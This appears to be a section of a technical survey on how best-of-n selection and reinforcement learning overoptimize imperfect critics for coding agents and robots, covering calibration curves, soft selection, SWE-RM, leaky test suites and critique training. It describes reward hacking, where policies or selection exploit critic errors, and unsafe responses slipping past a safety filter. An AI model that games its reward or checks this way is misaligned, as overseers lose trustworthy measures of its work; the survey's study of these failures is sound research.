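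Larger critics and more training data led to better gold scores and less overoptimization. Critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection than a smaller one because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the critic's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, a critic may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random noise alone doesn't explain the decline, because if the critic's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score rises more slowly than the critic's but never falls.

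Gao and colleagues also trained the policy with reinforcement learning against the same critics, and this too led to overoptimization. Reinforcement learning changed the policy's outputs much more than best-of-n did for the same improvement. When they compared the two methods at equal critic scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The gold model has the same architecture as the critics and may share some of their errors. If it does, the experiment understates the decline in real quality. The policies also answered general instructions, so the fitted values of α and β can't predict the number of samples at which output quality would peak with a coding critic.

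### Why an imperfect critic need not cause a decline

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define inference-time reward hacking as a fall in true quality beyond some value of n while the critic's score and the divergence continue to rise. They describe four possible curves: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

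The paper's main theorem states that the curve never turns more than once, whatever the true quality of the outputs, but this is too general. Suppose that in the worked example, one attempt in 10,000 is correct and scores even higher than the overrated ones. The curve would then turn twice, with success rising to 93%, falling to about 6% at 400 attempts, and climbing to 86% at 20,000, when the pool usually contains at least one of these top-scoring attempts.

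Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a more careful condition. They sort a policy's attempts by the critic's score and plot the share that is correct at each percentile. This is the calibration curve, Q(u), where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The success rate of best-of-n is a weighted average of this curve:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

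As n grows, the weight moves toward the highest scores. With 64 attempts, about half of the chosen ones come from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that the success rate can't turn more often than the calibration curve does, which gives conditions for each shape:

| Share correct as the score rises | Success as n grows |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises |
| Rises, then falls near the top | Rises, then falls, or falls from the start |
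| Falls, then rises near the top | Falls, then rises, or rises from the start |
| Falls throughout | Falls |

A poor critic can therefore be safe to use at any n. Suppose the share of correct attempts rises steadily from 40% at the lowest scores to 60% at the highest. This critic makes many mistakes, but more attempts always raise the success rate, from 50% at n = 1 toward 60%. The critic in the worked example makes far fewer mistakes, but they are concentrated among the highest-scoring attempts.

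The shape of the critic's errors determines what happens near the top. Gui and colleagues analyse a critic whose score is the true quality plus an independent error:

- **Normally distributed errors:** Large errors are so rare that a very high score almost always requires high quality as well. More attempts keep helping.
- **Laplace errors:** Large errors are somewhat more common. A very high score is still evidence of quality, but beyond some point a higher one adds nothing, so success levels off.
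- **Heavy-tailed errors:** Extreme errors are common enough that the highest scores come almost entirely from error. Success eventually returns to the single-attempt level, so any earlier gain disappears.

Best-of-n selection can do worse than random choice when the critic is least consistent about bad outputs, because those outputs then receive the most extreme scores, including the highest. In simulations of this case, one critic's chosen outputs got worse with more samples even though its ranking accuracy was 83%.

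A developer who tests with only a few attempts can't rule out a decline with more. Errors confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change the success rate by at most about 3 percentage points with 32 attempts, but they largely determine it with several thousand.

### Tests on answers with known correctness

Gui and colleagues tested the theory on a public collection of four policies' answers to problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. The collection has 32 answers per question, each either correct or incorrect. They applied 13 reward models to the five tasks, for 65 combinations.

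For six of the 13 reward models, the attempts in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average on MBPP+, the MBPP programming problems with more thorough tests. None of the models failed this way on the other tasks.

Only one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise and fall, with success peaking at two attempts and 5.9 points lower at 32. Three others made results worse from the start, by 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. Size evidently didn't prevent this, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters.

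Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the new measure at predicting which combinations would benefit from a limit on n. This is reassuring for developers who already test their critics' ranking accuracy on code. The calibration curve is still useful because it shows the values of n at which the chosen output starts to get worse.

These are short Python functions, and the reward models only read them. There is little comparable evidence for coding agents. In the agent experiments described earlier, the largest pool ranked by a learned critic was R2E-Gym's 26 attempts per task, where the quality of the critic's selections levelled off but did not fall. However, Shum and colleagues found that coding critics with too little training can make worse selections as the number of candidates grows.

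A plateau at 26 attempts is weak evidence about what happens with many more. If one attempt in 1,000 is overrated, a pool of 26 has only a 2.6% chance of containing one, while a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Developers may rarely run hundreds of attempts per task with coding agents because whole attempts are expensive, but automated searches over short programs can easily generate that many.

### Choosing a robot's next action

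Lookahead applies the same kind of selection at every step. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a simulated robot arm that has to move objects without hitting obstacles or people's hands. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, and the critic simulated each one and scored its predicted progress and safety.

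The researchers deliberately introduced errors into three versions of the critic's simulation. In one, the predicted positions of objects were off by around 10 centimetres. In another, the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and in the third it responded too strongly. The environment in which the robot acted stayed accurate.

| Setting | Candidates | Task completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
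|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, accurate critic | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All tasks, faulty critics | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a can of soda, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

Across all 60 tasks, selection with a faulty critic still helped. It produced about half of the accurate critic's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in safety violations. Khattar and colleagues chose the cases in the last two rows because they show a decline. These cases also had few runs, 50 per setting for the human-safety tasks and ten for the soda task, so chance may explain some of the drops.

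In a separate analysis, Khattar and colleagues found stronger evidence of the mechanism by replaying saved decisions and having the critic choose only among actions it predicted to be safe. The critic chose an action that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when it had five candidates, and in 161 when it had 75 candidates from the same situations. The larger pool was more likely to contain an action that looked both safe and productive because of an error in the critic's simulation. A stricter rule based on the same predictions couldn't remove these choices, because the critic had already predicted that they were safe.

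### Safety filters and the outputs they miss

When a filter runs before the critic, selection can also favor responses that the filter wrongly passed. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studied systems that discard responses a safety model classifies as unsafe, then return the remaining response with the highest reward score. The first OpenHands critic was part of a similar system that used tests as the filter.

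If the filter wrongly accepts one output in 1,000 and the reward model scores these outputs above all acceptable ones, best-of-n will almost certainly return one of them once n reaches several thousand. This can happen even when the filter's average error is tiny, because only its errors on highly scored outputs matter. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that best-of-n fails this way whenever wrongly accepted outputs become much more common than acceptable ones at the highest scores.

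The researchers tested the effect on 714 harmful prompts, with 256 responses to each from a Qwen2.5 model. Llama Guard, a safety model, filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier, from the safety benchmark HarmBench, determined which responses counted as unsafe. As n grew from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a newer reward model from Skywork in place of Beaver, the share fell to 6.8%.

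The comparison isolates the effect of the ranking, because the responses and the filter were the same for both reward models. With 256 responses, cases where the filter left only unsafe ones made up 1.6 percentage points of the total under either reward model. Cases where an unsafe response outranked an available safe one made up 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork. More sampling can therefore make the same imperfect filter either more or less harmful, depending on the critic that follows it. The absolute rates are less certain, because the HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes.

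### Softer selection

One remedy is to avoid always taking the highest score. In soft best-of-n, the system chooses attempt i with a probability that increases with its score s_i:

P(choose i) = exp(λ × s_i) ÷ Σ_j exp(λ × s_j)

When λ is 0, every attempt is equally likely to be chosen, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In the worked example, suppose overrated attempts score 1.0, correct ones 0.9 and plainly wrong ones 0.1. With 64 attempts and λ = 10, an overrated attempt is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as a correct one. But the pool contains around 32 correct attempts and usually no more than one or two overrated ones, so this method succeeds about 95% of the time, compared with 53% for choosing the highest-scoring attempt.

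The same softness hurts selection when correct attempts are rare. Suppose only one of 64 attempts is correct and scores 1.0, while the rest score 0.8. Best-of-n always returns the correct attempt, but soft selection with λ = 10 returns it only about 10% of the time. On hard tasks, where a large pool is most valuable, soft selection can lose much of the benefit of the extra attempts.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection with a critic that was misleading only about the 5% of responses it scored highest. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best λ gave around 10% more true reward than best-of-n. In the robot experiment, with 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too responsive. With errors in object positions, the gain was only 1.3 points. The gains in the robot experiment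 may be slightly too high, because Khattar and colleagues report the best of several settings on the same tasks, and the best setting differed for each type of error.

Soft selection adds almost no computation, but it doesn't save any attempts either. Choosing λ well requires some attempts with known outcomes.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson. For each task, it draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, generates that many attempts, and returns the one with the highest score. Under their assumptions, this comes very close to the best possible trade-off between the critic's score and divergence from the policy. It has one setting, μ, whereas soft best-of-n requires both n and λ.

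A good trade-off with the critic's score doesn't guarantee that the chosen output is actually good. In the worked example, Best-of-Poisson's success rate peaks at 91%, with an average of about 7.5 attempts, while ordinary best-of-n reaches 93% with exactly six. With an average of 64 attempts, Best-of-Poisson succeeds about 53% of the time, the same as ordinary best-of-n. It avoids this decline only if μ, which sets the average number of attempts, is chosen well.

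HedgeTune can choose the value of n, λ or μ using a set of outputs that have both critic scores and true quality scores. It converts the critic scores to percentiles and finds the value at which a small further increase no longer changes the expected true quality. If the quality curve turns more than once, this point might not be the overall maximum, so a developer should check the whole curve.

Most of the effort goes into obtaining the true scores. For code, a developer could use stored attempts at past tasks that have reliable tests, so the policy doesn't have to run again. The setting may stop being suitable when the policy, the critic or the kind of task changes.

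A simple limit on n can work as well as soft selection. Gui and colleagues chose limits using half of their data and tested them on the other half. For the six combinations that failed on code, limiting n raised success by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 attempts, and soft selection gave almost the same gain. Across all 65 combinations, the limit gained only 0.9 points and soft selection 0.7, because most reward models had no problem to correct. With a limit, the system also generates fewer attempts.

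### Caution about unfamiliar outputs

A different approach is to lower the scores of outputs that the critic is unlikely to judge well. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by training a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. On an unusual answer, the network's predictions tend to be worse, so the size of its error measures how unfamiliar the answer is. The system then selects by:

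adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

They tested this on answers by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with up to 512 answers per question. The second network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
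| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline on all three benchmarks but didn't eliminate it. On the two benchmarks outside the second network's training data, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model was therefore poor on those problems, and caution would probably help less with a better critic. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that caution rejected was wrong but also lacked the required format.

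Caution adds only about as much computation as running the reward model again on each answer. Training the second network requires typical outputs but no labels, so caution is easier to apply than HedgeTune when true scores are unavailable. Users still have to choose λ, although values from 0.6 to 0.8 all worked well on GSM8K.

Other pessimistic methods limit how strongly selection can concentrate on particular outputs, instead of penalising each unfamiliar one. Wachi and colleagues applied such a limit after the safety filter, and it kept the share of unsafe responses closer to its original level when Beaver ranked them. But with the better Skywork model and 256 responses, the share was 8.7% with the limit and 6.8% without it, because the limit also restricted selection when the critic's rankings were good.

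None of these experiments tested caution on code. A correct patch that takes an unusual approach could lose to a conventional one that is wrong. The penalty also wouldn't catch a mistake the policy makes often, because the second network would have learned to treat it as typical.

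## One critic used for selection and for training: SWE-RM

A critic's scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights so that it makes better attempts. Shum and colleagues built SWE-RM, a critic for coding agents, for both selection and training. They found that a critic good enough for selection can still make training fail.

### How SWE-RM learned to score attempts

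Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks came from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith, and covered about 170 projects, compared with 11 for SWE-Gym's critic. About 100,000 attempts were usable. Many of the rest were incomplete or contained malformed commands. The researchers used tests to label the attempts, and left out tasks that no attempt had solved because their tests are often too strict or their descriptions too vague.

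The critic is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active at a time, so it needs almost as little compute as a much smaller model. It reads the log and the final patch and calculates its score the same way as SWE-Gym's critic.

SWE-RM can read up to 256,000 tokens, while most earlier critics for coding agents stopped at 32,000. An attempt that doesn't fit gets no score, so the system can't select it even if it is correct. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of attempts and reached a selected score of 67.4%. With 64,000 tokens it could score 88.3% of attempts and reached 70.6%, and with 256,000 it could score all of them and reached 74.4%. The last 12% of attempts accounted for more than half the improvement, probably because the longest attempts tend to come from the hardest tasks.

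### Choosing among 32 attempts

The table compares SWE-RM with older critics on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE is an open-source coding agent whose two critics are improved versions of R2E-Gym's.

| Selection among 32 attempts by | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| No critic (single attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym's critic | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE's trained critic | 53.2% | 66.2% |
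| DeepSWE's generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM added 10.4 points with Flash and 7.6 with Max. The older critics added little or nothing, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. SWE-Gym's critic is limited to 32,000 tokens and DeepSWE's trained critic to 76,000, so many of the attempts were probably too long for them to process in full. The table also lists DeepSWE's two critics separately, although R2E-Gym's results suggest they would work much better together.

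SWE-RM also had an advantage with the two policies in the table because it was trained on their attempts. But it worked about as well on OpenHands-LM-32B, which supplied none of its training data. Selection by SWE-RM raised that policy's score from 37.2%, its published single-attempt result, to 48.8%.

### Critics with too little training data

To measure the effect of training data, Shum and colleagues trained versions of the critic on 500 to 100,000 attempts and tested them with up to 32 candidates per task. When the critic was trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts, the score achieved by selection could fall as the number of candidates grew, which is direct evidence of overoptimization in coding agents.

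The researchers attribute the decline to wrong attempts that are unlike any in the critic's training data, which the critic occasionally scores far too highly. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the wrongly chosen attempts were unusual, and a critic with little training could misjudge ordinary attempts too. The decline was also at most a few points, since all the scores in this experiment lie between about 50% and 58%.

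Increasing the training data from 25,000 to 100,000 attempts barely improved selection but roughly halved the calibration error, from 0.137 to 0.067 in Shum and colleagues' published version. A developer who only wants to choose among attempts could therefore stop at about 25,000, but the extra data may be worthwhile if the scores will also serve as rewards.

### Adding the critic's score to test results

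For the training experiments, the policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on agent attempts. It made 16 attempts at each training task. The training method is a relative of GRPO and makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. The reward combines the test result with the critic's score, which lies between 0 and 1:

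- **Passes the tests:** 1 + score
- **Fails the tests:** score
- **Doesn't finish:** score − 0.5

An attempt that passes never gets a lower reward than one that finishes and fails. The critic's main effect is to rank attempts with the same test result.

This is useful when all 16 attempts fail, because tests alone would then give the policy nothing to learn from. With the critic, an attempt that edited the right function might score 0.6 while the others score 0.1, so training favours it. But the differences could also be noise, and the method doesn't discount them for being small. It calculates each attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, as:

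advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 therefore have exactly the same effect as scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

The policy trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained with tests as the only reward. The tests-only policy improved slowly and levelled off early. The policy trained with only the critic improved quickly at first but finished below the one trained with both, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the critic's scores.

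They also tested the trained policies on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks, and the gains of 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other benchmarks make it less likely that this was luck. All these gains come from the same trained policies, though, so they don't show how much the result would vary across training runs.

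SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on these four benchmarks. A good critic could therefore substitute for tests on training tasks that lack them, although training SWE-RM itself required test results.

### Equal gains in selection, opposite results in training

Before building SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues compared two smaller-scale critics, each trained on 20,000 attempts:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
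|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Successes to failures in its training data | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Source of its training data | Several policies and task collections | Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-rebench |
| Reinforcement learning with its scores | Steady improvement | Unstable, then collapse |

Anyone who judged the two critics by selection alone would have considered them equally good. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while training uses the score of every attempt. Suppose a reliable critic and an erratic one score the same four attempts:

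| Attempt | Outcome | Reliable critic's score | Advantage | Erratic critic's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.37 |
| 2 | correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.1 | −1.37 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.6 | +0.34 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.4 | −0.34 |

Best-of-4 returns attempt 1 with either critic. But training with the erratic critic makes the correct attempt 2 less likely and the wrong attempt 3 more likely. These errors can build up, because each update changes what the policy produces next. Selection doesn't change the policy, so a mistake on one task doesn't affect the next.

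Adding test results to the reward would fix the problem in this example. The four rewards would be 1.9, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4, averaging 1.0, so training would favour only the two correct attempts. In the comparison of rewards, the poorly calibrated critic seems to have been the only source of reward, and adding tests might have kept the training stable.

Shum and colleagues conclude that a critic for training needs both a high AUC and good calibration. Critic B was worse on both, so the experiment can't show which one caused the collapse. They also overstate the theoretical case for calibration, arguing that a calibrated critic gives the same average update as the true outcomes would. If 60% of attempts succeed, a critic that scores every attempt 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing from it. Conversely, halving all of a critic's scores would ruin its calibration but leave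 the advantages unchanged when the critic is the only reward.

How each critic ranks attempts at the same task is a more likely cause, since training compares attempts only within a task. On eight randomly chosen tasks, critic A clearly separated correct attempts from wrong ones, while critic B's scores for the two overlapped. The reported AUCs are less direct evidence because they pool attempts at all 500 tasks. Calibration may still matter when the reward includes test results, because the size of the critic's scores then determines how much they count relative to the tests.

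Another experiment shows that selection results can be a poor measure of how well a critic's scores are calibrated. When the researchers changed the training data from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures, the critic's calibration error on Flash's attempts rose from 0.080 to 0.349, but Flash's score with selection fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%.

### What each gain costs

Selection with SWE-RM gained 7.6 to 10.4 points and training with it gained 3.0, but these gains are not directly comparable because the policies and baselines were different. The baseline for selection was a single attempt with no critic, while the baseline for training was reinforcement learning that already used tests, so the 3.0 points exclude whatever the tests contributed.

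Selection also takes more compute per task, since it requires 32 attempts and 32 critic scores, whereas a trained policy needs only one attempt. If reinforcement learning takes 100,000 attempts, selection's 31 extra attempts per task would add up to the same number after about 3,200 tasks. The real break-even point would be later, because training also has to update the weights. Selection would probably take less compute for a developer with a few hundred difficult bugs, while a company that runs an agent on thousands of tasks a day would soon make up for the compute used in training.

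Both approaches need the critic. Training SWE-RM on 100,000 attempts took about 20 hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 processors, but collecting more than 400,000 attempts probably required more resources.

### Selection after reinforcement learning: SWE-Master

Shum and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with a single attempt, so their results don't show whether the gains from training and selection combine. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both gains on the same policy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful attempts by two stronger models, then applied reinforcement learning with real test results as the reward. They selected patches with the SWE-World critic, which predicts a test report for each one.

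| Policy | Single attempt | Selection among eight |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 57.8% | 70.2% |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 70.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score by 3.6 points, or 18 tasks, but the selected score by only 0.6 points, or three tasks. The two methods probably help on some of the same tasks. If a policy solves a task in three of eight attempts, training can raise that rate, but a good critic can already pick one of the three successes. Selection still added 9.4 points after reinforcement learning and closed about 64% of the gap to the oracle score of 76.2%.

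This critic has access to the benchmark's hidden tests. A critic without them would miss more of the correct attempts, so reinforcement learning might make a larger difference to the score after selection.

Reinforcement learning can also increase the compute each attempt uses. The average attempt grew from about 94 steps after fine-tuning to 111 after reinforcement learning, because the policy ran more tests and revised its code more often.

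Sun and colleagues also used their SWE-World critic for training. Its predicted test results served as the reward for a policy based on the same Qwen model, and the policy's score rose from 52.0% to 55.0%. This 3-point gain is close to the 3.6 points Song and colleagues gained with real tests, although the two policies started from different scores. The critic's access to tests and a known fix is less of a problem in training, because training tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed.

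SWE-Master's training also collapsed at first, even though its rewards came from real tests. Early on, about 20% of attempts ran out of time or steps before the agent submitted a patch, and so received a reward of 0. Song and colleagues tested the unfinished work from these attempts and found that 24.3% already solved the task. They then had the system submit such patches automatically for half the normal reward, which stabilised training. Like critic B, the original rule gave low rewards to correct work.

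### Whether training amplifies a checker's mistakes

Training could also make wrong programs more common if the tests accept them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this by training two versions of the same model on 250 MBPP problems. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same. Zhang ran this comparison five times on each of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and fixed the main predictions and analyses in advance.

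In this experiment, a false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. The model wrote programs for each problem in groups of eight. In 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed was a false positive, so training on those groups encouraged only false positives.

Zhang found no sign that this started a feedback loop. For the main model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% late in training, a difference within the range of chance. The share didn't grow for Llama-3.2 either, and it fell for DeepSeek-Coder. The original tests inflated the Qwen model's training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on problems outside the training set it scored only 0.2 points lower than the version trained with the extra tests. The plausible loss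 was below 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance.

The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang examined 11 problems that persistently produced false positives. On nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Training had therefore mostly preserved existing mistakes rather than taught the models to exploit the tests.

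Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen model and could confirm only 48% as wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The 12% to 14% figure therefore overstates how often training rewarded only wrong programs.

The result may not apply to larger models or longer tasks, because the models were small, the programs were short, and training was brief. Training also raised scores on new MBPP problems by less than 3 points, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to undo. Zhang later trained two of the models for 800 steps instead of 400 and again found no growth. For DeepSeek-Coder this is fairly strong evidence, but for Llama-3.2 the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

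A learned critic could also affect training differently from a fixed set of tests. A wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so it has no advantage over correct programs in the same group. A critic can score a wrong attempt above every correct one, and training then pushes the policy towards the wrong attempt. This may be why training collapsed with critic B but not with MBPP's weak tests.

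Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, which problems would produce false positives. Before training, he sampled 16 programs per problem from each model and measured the share of passing programs that failed the extra tests. For the Qwen model, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives. The method requires a stronger set of tests, which MBPP has but most software projects don't.

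## Written critiques used at run time or for training

A written critique can explain what is wrong with an attempt, whereas a numerical score, such as SWE-RM's, only ranks it against others. In a revision loop, though, each critique usually helps with only one task. For example, an agent told that "the Unicode validator still accepts a newline" can repair its Django patch but may make the same kind of mistake on the next bug.

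Researchers have tried to get more lasting value from critiques by fine-tuning the policy on the corrected program, training the critic to write more useful critiques, or adding a general instruction to the agent's prompt, such as "search for other copies of a pattern before changing it".

### Turning critiques into training data

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, fine-tuned a policy on programs that another model had corrected using human critiques. They called the method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). It has five steps:

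1. The policy writes programs for a task, and tests identify the ones that fail.
2. A person explains what is wrong with one of these programs and how to fix it.
3. A second model, the refiner, rewrites the program using the critique.
4. The system keeps rewritten programs that pass the tests.
5. The researchers fine-tune the policy to produce the corrected program from the task description alone.

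In one example, a program had to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list but added up the three lowest numbers of any kind. The critique was to ignore zero and negative numbers, and the corrected program filtered them out. The policy trains only on the corrected programs, so it doesn't need critiques for new tasks.

The policy and the refiner were both versions of CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. The researchers used MBPP problems that the policy had never solved in 30 attempts. After training on 44 human repairs, the refiner fixed at least one program for 61% of 128 other problems, which provided 78 programs for fine-tuning the policy. The table shows the results on 100 test problems:

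| Fine-tuning data | One attempt | At least one of ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refiner's repairs from human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's repairs from its own critiques | 25% | 59% |

Fine-tuning on correct reference solutions lowered the single-attempt score, while fine-tuning on human repairs or the refiner's repairs raised it. The researchers suggest that these repairs are easier to learn from because they resemble the code the policy already writes. The evidence that critiques are better than human repairs is weaker, because ILF leads by only 3 points on 100 problems and required extra human work to train the refiner.

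InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote much worse critiques than people did. It found nothing to fix in 14% of a sample of 50 programs, all of which were wrong. But InstructGPT also wrote its own repairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the critiques. Human annotations took 27 minutes and cost $23 each on average, so a developer is unlikely to want to pay for one for every failed program. The cost is easier to justify when the annotations are used for training, which can also improve the policy on later tasks.

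### Training the critic while the policy stays fixed

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic and left the policy unchanged. Their method, CTRL, rewards a critique if the policy's revised program passes the tests, so an accurate critique gets no reward if the policy can't use it to fix the program.

The critic and the policy both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In the first stage, the model wrote critiques with the help of test results, and the researchers fine-tuned the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and code alone. In the second stage, the critic wrote several critiques of each program, and the policy made one revision from each. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded the critiques that led to correct programs. At run time, the critic gets no test results and ends each critique with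 a verdict. The loop of critique and revision stops when the verdict is "correct".

The table gives results on CodeContests. All figures are shares of the full set of problems.

| Critic | Rounds | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen | 1 | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen after the first stage | 1 | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
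| CTRL | 1 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| CTRL | 3 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| Untrained Qwen | 5 | 9.2% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.5% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| CTRL | 5 | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

The values in the last column look small because few programs were correct to begin with. After one round, the untrained critic led the policy to break about 23% of its correct programs, the critic after the first stage 38%, and CTRL 11%.

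Xie and colleagues model repeated revision with two probabilities. If each round fixes a wrong program with probability f and breaks a correct one with probability b, the success rate eventually settles at:

f ÷ (f + b)

In the untrained critic's first round, f = 2.5% and b = 23%, which implies a limit of about 10%, consistent with its actual score of 9.2% after five rounds. In CTRL's first round, f = 5.1% and b = 10.8%, which implies a limit of about 32%. If those rates had held, CTRL would have scored 22% after five rounds, but it scored 16.2%, probably because the problems left after each round are harder.

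CTRL helped much less on other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, it raised the score from 30.5% to 33.2% after one round and 33.4% after five. On MBPP+, it gained about 1 point. GPT-4o's critiques lowered the MBPP+ score from 77.8% to 74.6% over five rounds because they broke more programs than they fixed.

The trained critic also helped a stronger policy, raising GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, however, the untrained Qwen critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 35.5%, while CTRL raised it only to 34.1%. CTRL's critiques also tended to lead to slower code. With Qwen as the policy, after one round of critique, 16.6% of LiveCodeBench solutions timed out, compared with 10.5% without critiques.

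CTRL has to run its critic on every new task. Training the policy itself on the same 18,820 problems would avoid this, but Xie and colleagues don't include that alternative in their main comparisons. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trains one model both to solve problems and to critique solutions. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training only on critiques did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, so critique training seems to supplement training on writing code but not replace it.

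### GEPA: revising a lasting prompt

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still change its instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this by having a language model revise a system's prompts based on what went wrong. The process has five steps:

1. Split the training tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the original prompt on the validation set.
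2. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the original, and run it on a few feedback tasks.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the logs, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors, and ask it for a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If the average score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
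5. Repeat until the budget of attempts runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

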